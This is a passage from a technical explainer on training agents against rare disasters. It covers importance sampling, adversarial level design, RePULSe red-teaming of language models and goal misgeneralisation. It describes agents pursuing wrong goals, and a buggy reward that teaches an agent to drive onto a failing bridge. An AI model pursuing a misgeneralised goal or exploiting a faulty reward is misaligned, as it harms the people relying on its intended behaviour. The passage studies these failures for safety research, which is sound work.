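The model trained at 10% did almost as well as any other at both levels, so these scores alone give little reason to choose a higher risk level. A higher level would be worthwhile if it made answers more helpful, but a harm classifier doesn't measure helpfulness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing α.

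### Do the lowest scores contain the disasters?

CVaR training can prevent a disaster only if the reward model gives it one of the lowest scores. In the experiments above, the lowest-scoring text is mostly rude, negative or openly harmful. A courteous reply that reveals a customer's password could score well on both sentiment and toxicity. CVaR training would then ignore that reply along with the other high-scoring ones.

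Chaudhary and colleagues' examples show that a response can score well without being good. One opening called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off as it turned to the acting. The risk-averse model continued that the acting was fantastic, which earned a high score even though the finished review contradicts itself. The sentiment scores given above are averages over the most negative openings, so a rare terrible response to an ordinary opening would not affect them. Chaudhary and colleagues also plotted average scores across the full range of openings, where their method also did better than ordinary RLHF.

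Some reward models limit how heavily a disaster can be penalized, which has the same effect as clipping the reward. Liu and colleagues' toxicity score runs from 0 to 1, so even a disastrous response can be rated only slightly worse than a very rude one.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose one response in 10,000 is dangerous and the reward model gives it a very low score, but it also gives equally low scores to one harmless response in 100. At α = 1%, about 99% of the responses CVaR trains on are false alarms, and the model being trained mostly learns to avoid whatever triggers them.

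A developer can check for these problems before training by scoring a set of known disasters alongside ordinary responses. If the disasters don't fall within the worst α fraction of scores, lowering α will make the problem worse. It would be better to detect disasters separately, for example by searching each response for real passwords, and subtract a penalty from their scores large enough to put them at the bottom of the batch.

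## Simulating rare events more often and correcting for it

A batch of 400 journeys on the shortcut usually contains no disaster, and changing the objective can't add one. But a developer who controls the simulator can make disasters far more frequent than in reality. An agent trained directly on those episodes would greatly overestimate the shortcut's danger, so the developer multiplies each return by a weight that corrects for the raised disaster rate. This technique is called importance sampling, and the altered distribution of episodes is called the proposal distribution.

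The weight follows from the definition of expected return. Let p(x) be the true probability of an episode x, q(x) its probability in the altered simulator, and R(x) its return. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

E[R] = Σ p(x) R(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × R(x)

The right-hand side is an average over episodes from the altered simulator, with each return multiplied by

weight = true probability / simulated probability

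The result is correct on average as long as the altered simulator can produce every episode that contributes to the true expected return.

### The shortcut with extra disasters

Suppose the simulator makes the disaster happen in 20% of 500 journeys. Each disaster gets a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, and each clean journey gets 0.999/0.8 ≈ 1.25. The weighted returns are −25 and about +1.25, and their average is

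0.2 × (−25) + 0.8 × 1.249 ≈ −4

The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 0.5. With plain sampling it is about 7, and reducing it to 0.5 would take about 113,000 journeys. A run with 110 disasters instead of 100 gives an estimate of −4.5, which still favours the slow route.

The weights also help with forgetting. With a fixed step size of 0.01, an unweighted disaster moves the estimate by about 50, but a weighted one moves it by about 0.2. Disasters are also frequent in the simulation, so the estimate mostly stays between −5.5 and −2.5.

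Importance sampling doesn't fix a learning rule that discards the size of a loss. In the earlier GRPO example, the weighted returns above lower the shortcut's average score only from +3.98 to about +0.7, so training would still favour it unless the developer removed the division by the standard deviation.

The developer also has to choose how often to simulate the disaster.

| Share of journeys with a disaster | Weight of a disaster | Weight of a clean journey | Standard error with 500 journeys |
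|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (plain sampling) | 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 83% | 0.0012 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 999 | 1.4 |

All four rows give the right answer on average only if the developer knows the disaster's true probability. Suppose they think it is one in 10,000 when it is really one in 1,000. At a simulated rate of 20%, each disaster then gets a weight of 0.0005, and the estimate becomes

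0.2 × 0.0005 × (−5,000) + 0.8 × 1.25 ≈ +0.5

The agent takes the shortcut. The standard error is only 0.07, so the wrong estimate looks more precise than the right one did. Running more episodes won't reveal the mistake, but recalculating the weights for other values of p will show how much the answer depends on it, without new simulation. A developer who can't rule out a probability above the break-even point of one in 5,001 shouldn't rely on the +0.5 estimate.

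### Letting the algorithm set the rate

Frank and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the simulated rate of rare events as it learns. They assume each step is either normal or rare. With probability ε, a rare event determines the next state, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the next state depends on the agent's action. The simulator replaces ε with a higher rate and changes nothing else, so a rare step gets the weight ε/(simulated rate) and a normal step gets (1 − ε)/(1 − simulated rate).

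The simulated rate starts at one half. For each state, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much rare events contribute to its value (T) and how much normal events contribute (U). It then sets

simulated rate = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

within limits that stop either kind of event from disappearing. The rate therefore depends on how much an event matters as well as on how often it happens. For the shortcut, T is −5 and U is about +1, which gives the 83% in the table.

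Frank and colleagues proved that if the algorithm stores its value estimates in a table, they converge to the true values. If it computes them as a weighted sum of features, they converge to the same answer as ordinary learning. Both proofs apply to evaluating a fixed policy and don't cover finding a better one.

Frank and colleagues' largest test simulated a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A fixed policy built the cheapest kind of network, a tree with nine links, in which any broken link cuts off some cities and incurs large penalties. They put the chance of at least one failure on a given day at about 0.009, though the rate they give of one failure per link every 1,460 days implies 0.006. The algorithm raised the daily chance to 0.155, as if each link failed every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while ordinary learning took much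 longer to reach the same value.

Each episode covered ten years, so even at the natural rate it contained about 33 days with a failure. Ordinary learning therefore had failures to learn from, whereas on the shortcut it usually would have none. The test thus shows that the method reduces noise when failures are costly and fairly infrequent.

The method needs a simulator that can change how often the rare event occurs. The event must be identified in advance, and its true probability must be known and must not depend on the agent's actions. Frank and colleagues mention that an algorithm could learn the probability from data, but they expect that to be difficult in practice.

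If the agent's actions do affect how likely the event is, using the same weight for every action can make the agent misjudge their values. Suppose the bridge collapses once in 500 fast journeys and once in 10,000 slow ones. Crossing fast is then worth about −9 and crossing slowly about +0.5. If the simulator triggers a collapse in 20% of journeys at either speed and uses a weight of 0.005 for both, the agent will value both at −4 and have no reason to slow down. The developer could give each speed its own weight, but would need to know the probability of collapse at each speed.

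*FIRE* (2022) uses the same adaptive rate and weights to train an agent that chooses its own actions. The agent manages edge computing, which runs services on servers close to their users, and the rare events are failures.

### Learning the proposal while the policy trains

The developer may know which conditions the simulator can vary but not which of them lead to disasters. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, give the example of a simulated helicopter whose designer can set the wind but doesn't know which winds matter. Their algorithm learns the proposal distribution alongside the policy by repeating these steps:

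1. Run an episode with the current policy, in conditions drawn from the current proposal.
2. Weight the episode and use it to improve the policy's expected return.
3. Adjust the proposal so that future policy updates will vary less.

The third step simulates a condition more often if it produces large, uncertain updates. The algorithm also adjusts the step size separately for each policy parameter, because a step size that suits everyday rewards would be far too large for a disaster.

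Ciosek and Whiteson tested their algorithm on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to drive back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary agent improved in normal episodes but barely improved overall, because the rare episodes accounted for most of the expected penalty. Their algorithm learned to simulate the rare event about 80% of the time when the agent could tell which kind of episode it was in, and about 90% when it couldn't. In both cases it did much better than the ordinary agent.

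The algorithm was slower to learn the normal episodes. When the agent couldn't tell normal and rare episodes apart, it soon caught up, because what it learned in rare episodes also helped in normal ones. In a harder version, the rare event happened only if two triggers occurred together, and the algorithm learned to make both more common. It also taught a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was usually far away but occasionally close. The ordinary agent never learned to avoid the wall.

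These results were averages over 48 runs, but the rarest event with a stated probability occurred once in 100 episodes. The algorithm learns its proposal from sampled episodes, so if it starts at the natural rate, it has to encounter a disaster before it can learn to simulate it more often. It also needs the true probability of each condition. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also assumes that these probabilities are known for this kind of problem, and warns that policies may transfer poorly to reality because simulators are imperfect.

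CeSoR, described in the previous section, also learns which conditions to simulate, but it favours those that lead to the worst returns. Ciosek and Whiteson's algorithm still maximises the average return.

### Concentrating on dangerous moments in driving

A long drive may contain only a few seconds in which a crash is possible. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this rarity as a major obstacle to making self-driving cars safe with deep learning. Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by deleting the uneventful moments from the training data.

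In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to control the eight cars nearest a self-driving car, giving it a reward of 20 whenever the self-driving car crashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then kept only the steps at which a crash was possible soon afterwards and joined them together, which removed 99.3% of all steps and 80.5% of complete episodes. With this change, the network learned to cause crashes. The researchers also proved that deleting steps in this way keeps the policy updates correct on average and makes them far less noisy.

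The researchers also trained surrounding traffic to serve as a proposal distribution for testing. This raised the crash rate from 1.6 in 10 million simulated drives to 3.2 in 1,000, and the weighted results matched those from natural traffic. In a different training procedure, the network collected its training data with the same proposal it was learning. It caused more and more crashes, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. The researchers solved this by collecting the data with a fixed distribution instead.

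University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes later work in which members of the same group trained the self-driving car itself. Henry Liu, who led the work, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training on one weakness creates another. The group found that training on both near misses and crashes worked better than training on crashes alone. Near misses are about 1,000 times more common in simulation, and they include examples of a car escaping danger. The approach improved safety by 90% on a test track, although the university's announcement doesn't describe how the researchers measured this. The shortcut has no near misses, so the approach wouldn't help there.

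OpenDriveLab reports similar gains from its World Engine system, which further trains a driving model in a photorealistic simulator. Adding more ordinary driving data soon brought little further improvement on rare dangerous scenes. The simulator training improved performance on those scenes as much as about 14 times more ordinary data would have. Each simulated test lasted four seconds and used a scene chosen for being dangerous, so the results don't measure how often the car would crash in everyday traffic.

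### Finding bad outputs from language models

A language model has no setting that makes bad answers more common. Zhao and colleagues instead train a second model to produce them, in a method they call RePULSe. The second model tries to match a target distribution in which

probability of an output ∝ probability under the first model × e^(−β × reward)

β sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. Suppose a bad output has a reward of −5 and a probability of one in a million, and every other output has a reward of +5. With β = 1, the bad output makes up about 2% of the target distribution, and with β = 2 it makes up more than 99%. The target includes the first model's probabilities, so training concentrates on the failures that the first model is most likely to produce.

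At each step, the second model generates several outputs for a prompt and learns to match the target more closely. Each output gets a weight equal to its target probability divided by its probability under the second model, rescaled so that the weights for the prompt add up to 1. The first model then learns from its own outputs in the usual way to raise its average reward, and at the same time lowers the probability of the second model's outputs in proportion to their weights.

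After their two-token experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on two larger models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. They used 20,000 prompts, some of them ordinary requests and others attempts to provoke harmful answers, and counted an output as bad if a reward model scored it below a very low threshold. They compared RePULSe with two standard algorithms, one of those algorithms plus a penalty for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that used outputs from the first model instead of the second.

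For the smaller model, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs when bad outputs were already rare. For the larger model, it improved the trade-off more generally. Results were similar for the average reward of the worst 0.01% of outputs from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger one. RePULSe also seemed to make both models harder to attack with automatically generated text added to the prompt, but that test used only ten prompts.

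Each RePULSe step takes about twice as much computation, because two models generate outputs. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of outputs, so RePULSe updated the first model half as often. This mattered little because training had nearly stopped improving the models. In settings where the models were still improving, the standard algorithms did much better with twice as many updates. RePULSe might also work poorly on a model that already rarely fails, since the second model would have few failures to learn from. The second model is trained to be harmful, so a developer would have to keep it secure.

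### Signs that the weights are failing

A few very large weights are a bad sign, because the estimate then depends on a few episodes. If the simulator gives each of 500 journeys a 99.9% chance of disaster, 61% of runs contain no journey without a disaster and give an estimate of −5. Another 30% contain exactly one, which carries nearly all the weight and moves the estimate to −3.

Long episodes can cause the same problem, because the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a journey has 100 legs, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, and the simulator raises each chance to 20%. A journey with no disasters then occurs about once in 5 billion simulated journeys and has a weight of about 4 billion. Feng and colleagues avoided this by letting most cars behave naturally most of the time, since a step has a weight of 1 when the simulator doesn't change its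 probability.

A developer can also limit the weights by running some episodes in the unaltered simulator. If a fifth of episodes are run this way, every possible episode is at least a fifth as likely to be sampled as it is to occur in reality, so no weight can exceed 5.

Estimates that vary widely between runs can mean that the proposal samples a type of failure too rarely. Suppose the shortcut also has landslides, which are as likely and as costly as the bridge collapse, so its true value is about −9. The developer raises only the collapse's probability to 20%. About two-thirds of runs contain no landslide and give an estimate near −4, while a run with one landslide gives about −16. The average over many runs is still about −9.

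If the altered simulator can't produce landslides at all, every run gives about −4 and the estimates look stable. Checking that the weights average about 1 is too insensitive to help, because leaving out a one-in-1,000 event lowers the average only to 0.999. The developer has to compare the types of failure in the simulated episodes with accident reports or with results from a different proposal.

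A learned proposal can also narrow during training until it produces only a few kinds of bad output. One training rule that Zhao and colleagues tried could cause this, because when all of the second model's samples for a prompt were identical, the rule made that output even more likely. They chose a rule that makes no update in that case.

### Leaving the extra disasters uncorrected

Some developers simply train on extra disasters without weights. If 20% of journeys on the shortcut end in disaster, the agent values it at

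0.2 × (−5,000) + 0.8 × 1 ≈ −999

This is the shortcut's CVaR at a risk level of 0.5%, because both calculations multiply the disaster's probability by 200. So a developer who leaves out the weights has in effect chosen a very cautious objective. If the disaster's penalty were only 500, the shortcut would be worth taking, with an average return of about +0.5 per journey, but the agent would value it at −99 and refuse it.

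Leaving out the weights does less harm when the agent gets a warning before it acts. Suppose the bridge collapses only in storms, and the agent sees a storm warning before it chooses a route. The best route in a storm doesn't depend on how often storms happen, so simulating extra storms gives the agent more practice without changing the right choice. The original shortcut has no warning, so the agent needs the true probability of a collapse to choose well.

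RePULSe also doesn't correct for the extra failures it samples. Its weights focus training on bad outputs and don't restore their natural frequency. Zhao and colleagues did this deliberately because they wanted fewer bad outputs than maximising average reward would give. They point out that when training also penalises a model for drifting from its original version, reducing bad outputs beyond a certain point must lower the average return.

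A developer who wants extra caution can also keep the weights and calculate them from a deliberately high probability of disaster. If they assume the disaster happens once in 100 journeys, the shortcut's value is about −49. Anyone reviewing the training can see how much caution the developer added.

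## Searching for environments in which the agent fails

Importance sampling works best when the developer knows which conditions are dangerous and how often they occur. A developer who knows neither can train a second learner, called the adversary, to look for conditions in which the agent does badly. The adversary chooses a level, which is one configuration of an adjustable environment, such as a maze layout or the state of a bridge. The agent acts in that level and learns from the result. As the agent improves, the adversary has to find new weaknesses.

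The safety argument for this approach comes from posts by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, on catastrophes and worst-case performance. If a single failure can cause irreversible damage, a good average over the training episodes is not enough. An adversary therefore searches for the situations where the agent would fail worst, and the agent trains on them. Developers can also use an adversary just to test a finished agent.

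### An adversary that minimises return

The simplest adversary earns exactly what the agent loses. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against one. They reasoned that errors in a simulator act like unexpected forces. For example, if a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like an extra push against the robot's foot. They therefore let the adversary push on certain points of the robot's body, and they alternated two steps:

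1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent to earn more reward despite the pushes.
2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary to push in ways that reduce the agent's reward.

In the pole-balancing task, an effective attack by the adversary was to push the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving quickly and the pole was upright. The cart then had to go even faster to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down.

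Pinto and colleagues ran 50 training runs per task. Agents trained against the adversary performed better than ordinary agents when the robot's mass or the ground's friction changed. On four of the five tasks, they also got higher average reward with no disturbance. On three tasks, the best ordinary agent did about as well as the best adversarially trained one, so part of the gain came from fewer bad runs.

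The method resembles CVaR training, because the adversary steers the agent into its worst episodes. The developer sets the strength of the pushes instead of a risk level, and stronger pushes correspond to a smaller α. But there is no formula for converting push strength into α, so the developer doesn't know the probability of the episodes the agent is preparing for. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites later work that found that training can be unstable even in simple linear systems, and that the method may fail to prevent catastrophes because it doesn't model risk explicitly.

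A more basic problem is that the adversary can lower the agent's return by making the task impossible. Suppose the adversary can choose among three levels on the roads from the running example. Regret is the best return achievable on a level minus the agent's return on that level.

| Level | Return, slow route | Return, shortcut | Regret, slow route | Regret, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge holds | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
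| Bridge collapses | 0 | −5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Flood destroys both roads | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return will always choose the flood. The agent then loses 10,000 on either route and learns nothing about the bridge.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) observed this in a simulated hopping robot. They gradually strengthened the adversary until it could apply as much force as the robot, and the robot's reward then fell to zero and stayed there. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how often an adversary chose impossible levels in mazes where a mouse searches for cheese. When the adversary minimised return, the mouse had no path to the cheese in about 80% of the training levels, compared with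 about 18% of levels drawn at random. The trained agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

### An adversary that maximises regret

An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing the flood, because no agent could have done better there. It gains most by collapsing the bridge when the agent takes the shortcut. The agent then aims to make its largest regret over all levels as small as possible, a rule called minimax regret. Dennis and colleagues trace this rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, and the rule of maximising the worst return to Abraham Wald.

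To calculate regret, one has to know the best achievable return. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced, estimates it with a second agent called the antagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the agent's average return.
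4. Training updates the agent to reduce this estimate, and updates the antagonist and the adversary to increase it.

If neither the agent nor the antagonist can solve a level, the estimate is zero. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve but the agent can't. Training therefore starts with simple levels and moves on to harder ones.

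In the maze experiments, the adversary placed the agent, the goal and then the walls, one at a time. The researchers tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. In one, Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, agents trained against a return-minimising adversary in 10%, and agents trained on random levels in none. In another maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

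Dennis and colleagues also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible. The proof assumes that a single policy can succeed in all of them, and that the difference between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. The shortcut doesn't meet the first condition because the agent can't see whether the bridge will hold, so no policy can both earn the +1 when it holds and avoid the loss when it collapses.

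### Storing and editing difficult levels

It is hard to train an adversary to build levels, because it places many pieces before it learns whether the result was useful. Prioritised level replay avoids this by drawing levels at random and returning to the useful ones. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, describe these steps for each episode:

1. Decide at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one.
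2. For a replay, favour levels with high scores and levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time.
3. Play the level, train on the episode and update the level's score.

The score measures how far the returns in the latest episode differed from the agent's predictions. The chance of replaying a level is

(1 − ρ) × (share based on score) + ρ × (share based on time since last played)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The second term is there because scores go out of date as the agent changes. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, the method improved performance on unseen levels in 10 games.

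Replay could help with disasters that are scarce in training or that the agent tends to forget. Suppose each level has a number that fixes everything random in it, including whether the bridge collapses. The agent's predictions would be badly wrong the first time the bridge collapsed, so the level would get a high score and the agent would soon train on it again. Once the agent learned to avoid the bridge, the score would fall, but the second term would still bring the level back occasionally. However, replay can only help with collapses after the algorithm has drawn a level that contains one.

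In the original method, the agent also trains on new random levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced a "robust" version that uses new levels only to estimate regret and trains only on the levels it replays. The paper proves that the fewer random levels the agent trains on, the closer it is to minimax regret once training has settled.

Random draws seldom produce complicated levels. ACCEL, the algorithm of Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, also edits the levels it has stored:

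1. Start with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Replay a stored level with high regret and train on it.
3. Make a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing walls.
4. Run the agent on the edited level without training, and store the level if its regret is high.

In mazes much larger than any in training, ACCEL agents reached the goal in 53% of trials. Agents trained with robust replay did so in 25%, and agents trained with the other methods failed. On a task of walking over rough ground, ACCEL agents scored about 75% of the maximum, almost three times as much as the next best method. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that some of the other agents may have learned to avoid falling, which lost them 100 points, instead of learning to walk. If so, training on too many levels that are too hard can make agents too cautious.

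ACCEL assumes that a small change to a level changes its regret only slightly, which may not hold for disasters. Suppose a bridge collapses only if three particular supports are all weak. A level with one or two weak supports looks no more dangerous than a level with none, so ACCEL is no more likely to keep it and build on it.

Researchers still use prioritised replay. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies it to episodes generated by a world model, a neural network that has learned to simulate an environment. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose which stored levels an agent practises. For language models, RePULSe also trains a second model to find the first one's failures. It favours the most likely failures, whereas a regret-maximising adversary chooses levels without regard to how likely they are.

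### The price of ignoring probability

Suppose the adversary chooses whether the bridge holds or collapses, and the agent has to choose a route without knowing. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability x, its expected regret is 1 − x when the bridge holds and 5,000x when it collapses. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

1 − x = 5,000x, so x = 1/5,001

The agent therefore avoids the shortcut almost entirely, which is right when the bridge collapses once in 1,000 journeys. But the calculation doesn't include p, so the agent would still avoid the shortcut if the bridge collapsed once in a billion journeys, even though the shortcut would then be worth +0.999995 on average. It would forgo about a billion in everyday gains for each loss of 5,000 it prevented.

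A developer can make probability matter again by letting the adversary set only the rate of collapse, up to some limit, while chance decides whether the bridge collapses on each journey. With a limit of one in a billion, the shortcut is the better route at every rate the adversary can choose, so the agent always takes it. With a limit of one in 1,000, the agent takes it on about 20% of journeys. This balances the gain of 1 it misses by avoiding the shortcut if the bridge never collapses against the average loss of 4 from taking it if the bridge collapses at the highest rate. The developer needs evidence for the limit but doesn't need to know the exact rate.

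### Rare levels and wrong goals

The most direct evidence on rare levels comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, if a mouse is trained to find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, it may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere penalise this mistake.

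The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises expected return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If informative levels make up a share of at most ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can meet this condition. It loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each informative one, so its average shortfall is at most ε. With a tolerance of 1% and informative levels making up 0.5% of training, a mouse that ignores the cheese could count as fully trained. It would fail in use if the cheese were usually somewhere else. The theorem proves that this can happen, but not how often it does.

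The second theorem concerns minimax regret, the smallest achievable value of the largest regret. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal on every level, so minimax regret is zero. A policy whose largest regret is at most ε then has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one it meets in use, however rare the informative levels were in training. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within δ of the largest, the bound becomes ε + δ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every mix must be within ε of minimax regret.

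They tested these ideas on three maze tasks.

| Task | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Informative levels | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

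The share of informative levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 10, with extra runs at zero and 100%. The researchers compared ordinary training on random levels with robust replay and ACCEL, then tested every agent on informative levels only. They also compared two ways of measuring regret. One subtracted the agent's current average return from the best return it had ever achieved on that level. The other used the exact best possible return, which can be calculated in a small maze.

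In most cases, the regret-based methods selected informative levels more often than those levels occurred, and agents learned the right goal even when informative levels were too rare for ordinary training to succeed. On the corner task, all of these methods succeeded when 1% of levels were informative, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust on all three tasks at every share above zero, even one in 100,000.

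On keys and chests, however, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The informative levels had only three chests, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance. Its best return so far was well below what was possible, so its estimated regret was too low. The adversary therefore skipped the levels that were most useful for training the agent.

On the dish task, when informative levels were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were less effective than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. The regret-based methods took about twice as long for the same amount of training, because they also had to run the agent on levels to score them.

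The size of the problem depended partly on the researchers' design, which made the dish more prominent than the cheese in the agent's observations. When they gave the two equal prominence, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares.

### From wrong goals to disasters

These experiments concern wrong goals, and missing the cheese loses only as much reward as finding it gains. A disaster lowers the return far more than an everyday success raises it, so it has more influence on expected return. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages 4 less per journey than the best policy, so training that gets within 1 of the best average would reject the shortcut. But the first theorem measures the shortfall as a share of the full range of returns. The shortcut's returns range from −5,000 to +1, so on that scale the shortfall is only 0.08%. A training method whose errors grow with the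 range of returns can still fail to account for the disaster.

The second theorem doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that the agent can see the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended it to hidden levels, where the agent's average shortfall in use can be as large as ε plus

(smallest achievable largest regret) − (smallest achievable average regret in use)

For the shortcut, the first term is about 0.9998. If the bridge collapses once in 1,000 journeys, the second term is 0.999, so the guarantee is almost as strong as before. If it collapses once in a billion, the second term is about 0.000005, and the agent can lose nearly all the benefit of the shortcut. So the theorem protects against disasters that are frequent enough to matter, but allows the agent to be extremely cautious about rarer ones.

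Hidden levels can also stall training. Once the agent has reduced its largest regret on the bridge to 0.9998, it can't improve further there, but the adversary can keep choosing the bridge because no other level has higher regret. The agent may then never practise on a different road where it has a regret of 0.5 from a mistake it could easily correct. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this stagnation. Its algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps the limit on the largest regret while the agent continues to learn from other levels.

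### What the adversary needs

The adversary can find a disaster only if it can generate a level in which the disaster can happen. When no training levels were informative, robust replay and the main version of ACCEL failed because neither could move the cheese out of the corner. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese succeeded. A more capable adversary may be better at finding informative levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect, but it can't find a bridge collapse if the simulator doesn't model collapses.

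The reward also has to be correct in the levels the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. Suppose a bug gives the agent +100 for arriving early when it falls from the bridge. The slow route then has a regret of 100 whenever the bridge collapses. The adversary will often choose collapses, and the agent will learn to drive onto the failing bridge.

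Finally, the developer has to measure regret, which is difficult when outcomes within a level are random. Suppose every level has a one-in-1,000 chance of collapse, and the algorithm estimates regret by comparing the agent's average return with its best return so far, which is +1. An agent that correctly takes the slow route averages 0, so its estimated regret is 1, although its true regret is 0. An agent that takes the shortcut usually averages +1 over a small batch, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is about 4. The adversary would then treat the agent with the correct policy as the one with more to learn. PAIRED can make the same mistake because it uses the antagonist's highest return.

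A developer can avoid this by making the collapse a fixed feature of certain levels, which makes regret easy to measure. But the adversary then doesn't account for how rare those levels are, so the agent becomes as cautious about a one-in-a-billion collapse as about a one-in-1,000 collapse.

### Whether training converges

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust replay and ACCEL hold only if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary could do better by changing only its own strategy. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work didn't show that training would reach an equilibrium. It probably won't when the agent and adversary are both neural networks, as in PAIRED.

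Monette and colleagues use a simpler adversary, which keeps a probability for each level in a fixed list and raises the probabilities of levels with high regret. A bonus for variety prevents it from settling on a single level. It also learns much faster than the agent, so it can keep up with changes in the policy. They proved that this procedure converges to a point where neither the agent nor the adversary can gain much by making small changes. This guarantee is weaker than minimax regret, since a very different policy might still be better. The proof also requires a finite list of levels, so the adversary can't find a disaster that isn't on the list. In experiments, a practical version that relaxed some of the proof's assumptions outperformed earlier methods on two of three environments.

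Monette and colleagues also tried replacing regret with a score called learnability, which their convergence proof doesn't cover. In its original form, for tasks that end in success or failure, the score is

success rate × (1 − success rate)

A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one it solves 999 times in 1,000 scores about 0.001. This scoring directs practice to levels of medium difficulty, which is useful for teaching skills. It is counterproductive for rare disasters, because the agent would get the least practice on levels where it almost never fails, however large the loss when it does.

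## Teaching an agent about disasters that no episode contains

Every method described so far requires the disaster to appear in the data, in an altered simulator or in a level that an adversary can build. Otherwise, the agent can learn about it only from outside its episodes, through a person, a text, a rule or an assumption that the developer built in.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor, as a medical AI might ask its supervising doctor. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does the same.

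The payoff of a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is therefore a product:

payoff at step 1 × payoff at step 2 × … × payoff at step T

Averaging the payoffs would hide the danger. If the payoff is 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the average is also 0.999, but the product is about 0.37. Researchers who study agents that learn while acting usually aim for an average shortfall per step that approaches zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rarer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want the total to approach zero. They define this shortfall, or regret, as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

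The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, which must therefore carry over to similar inputs. The paper calls this assumption local generalisation. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did for another input x′, then

loss in payoff from copying ≤ L × distance between x and x′

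where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

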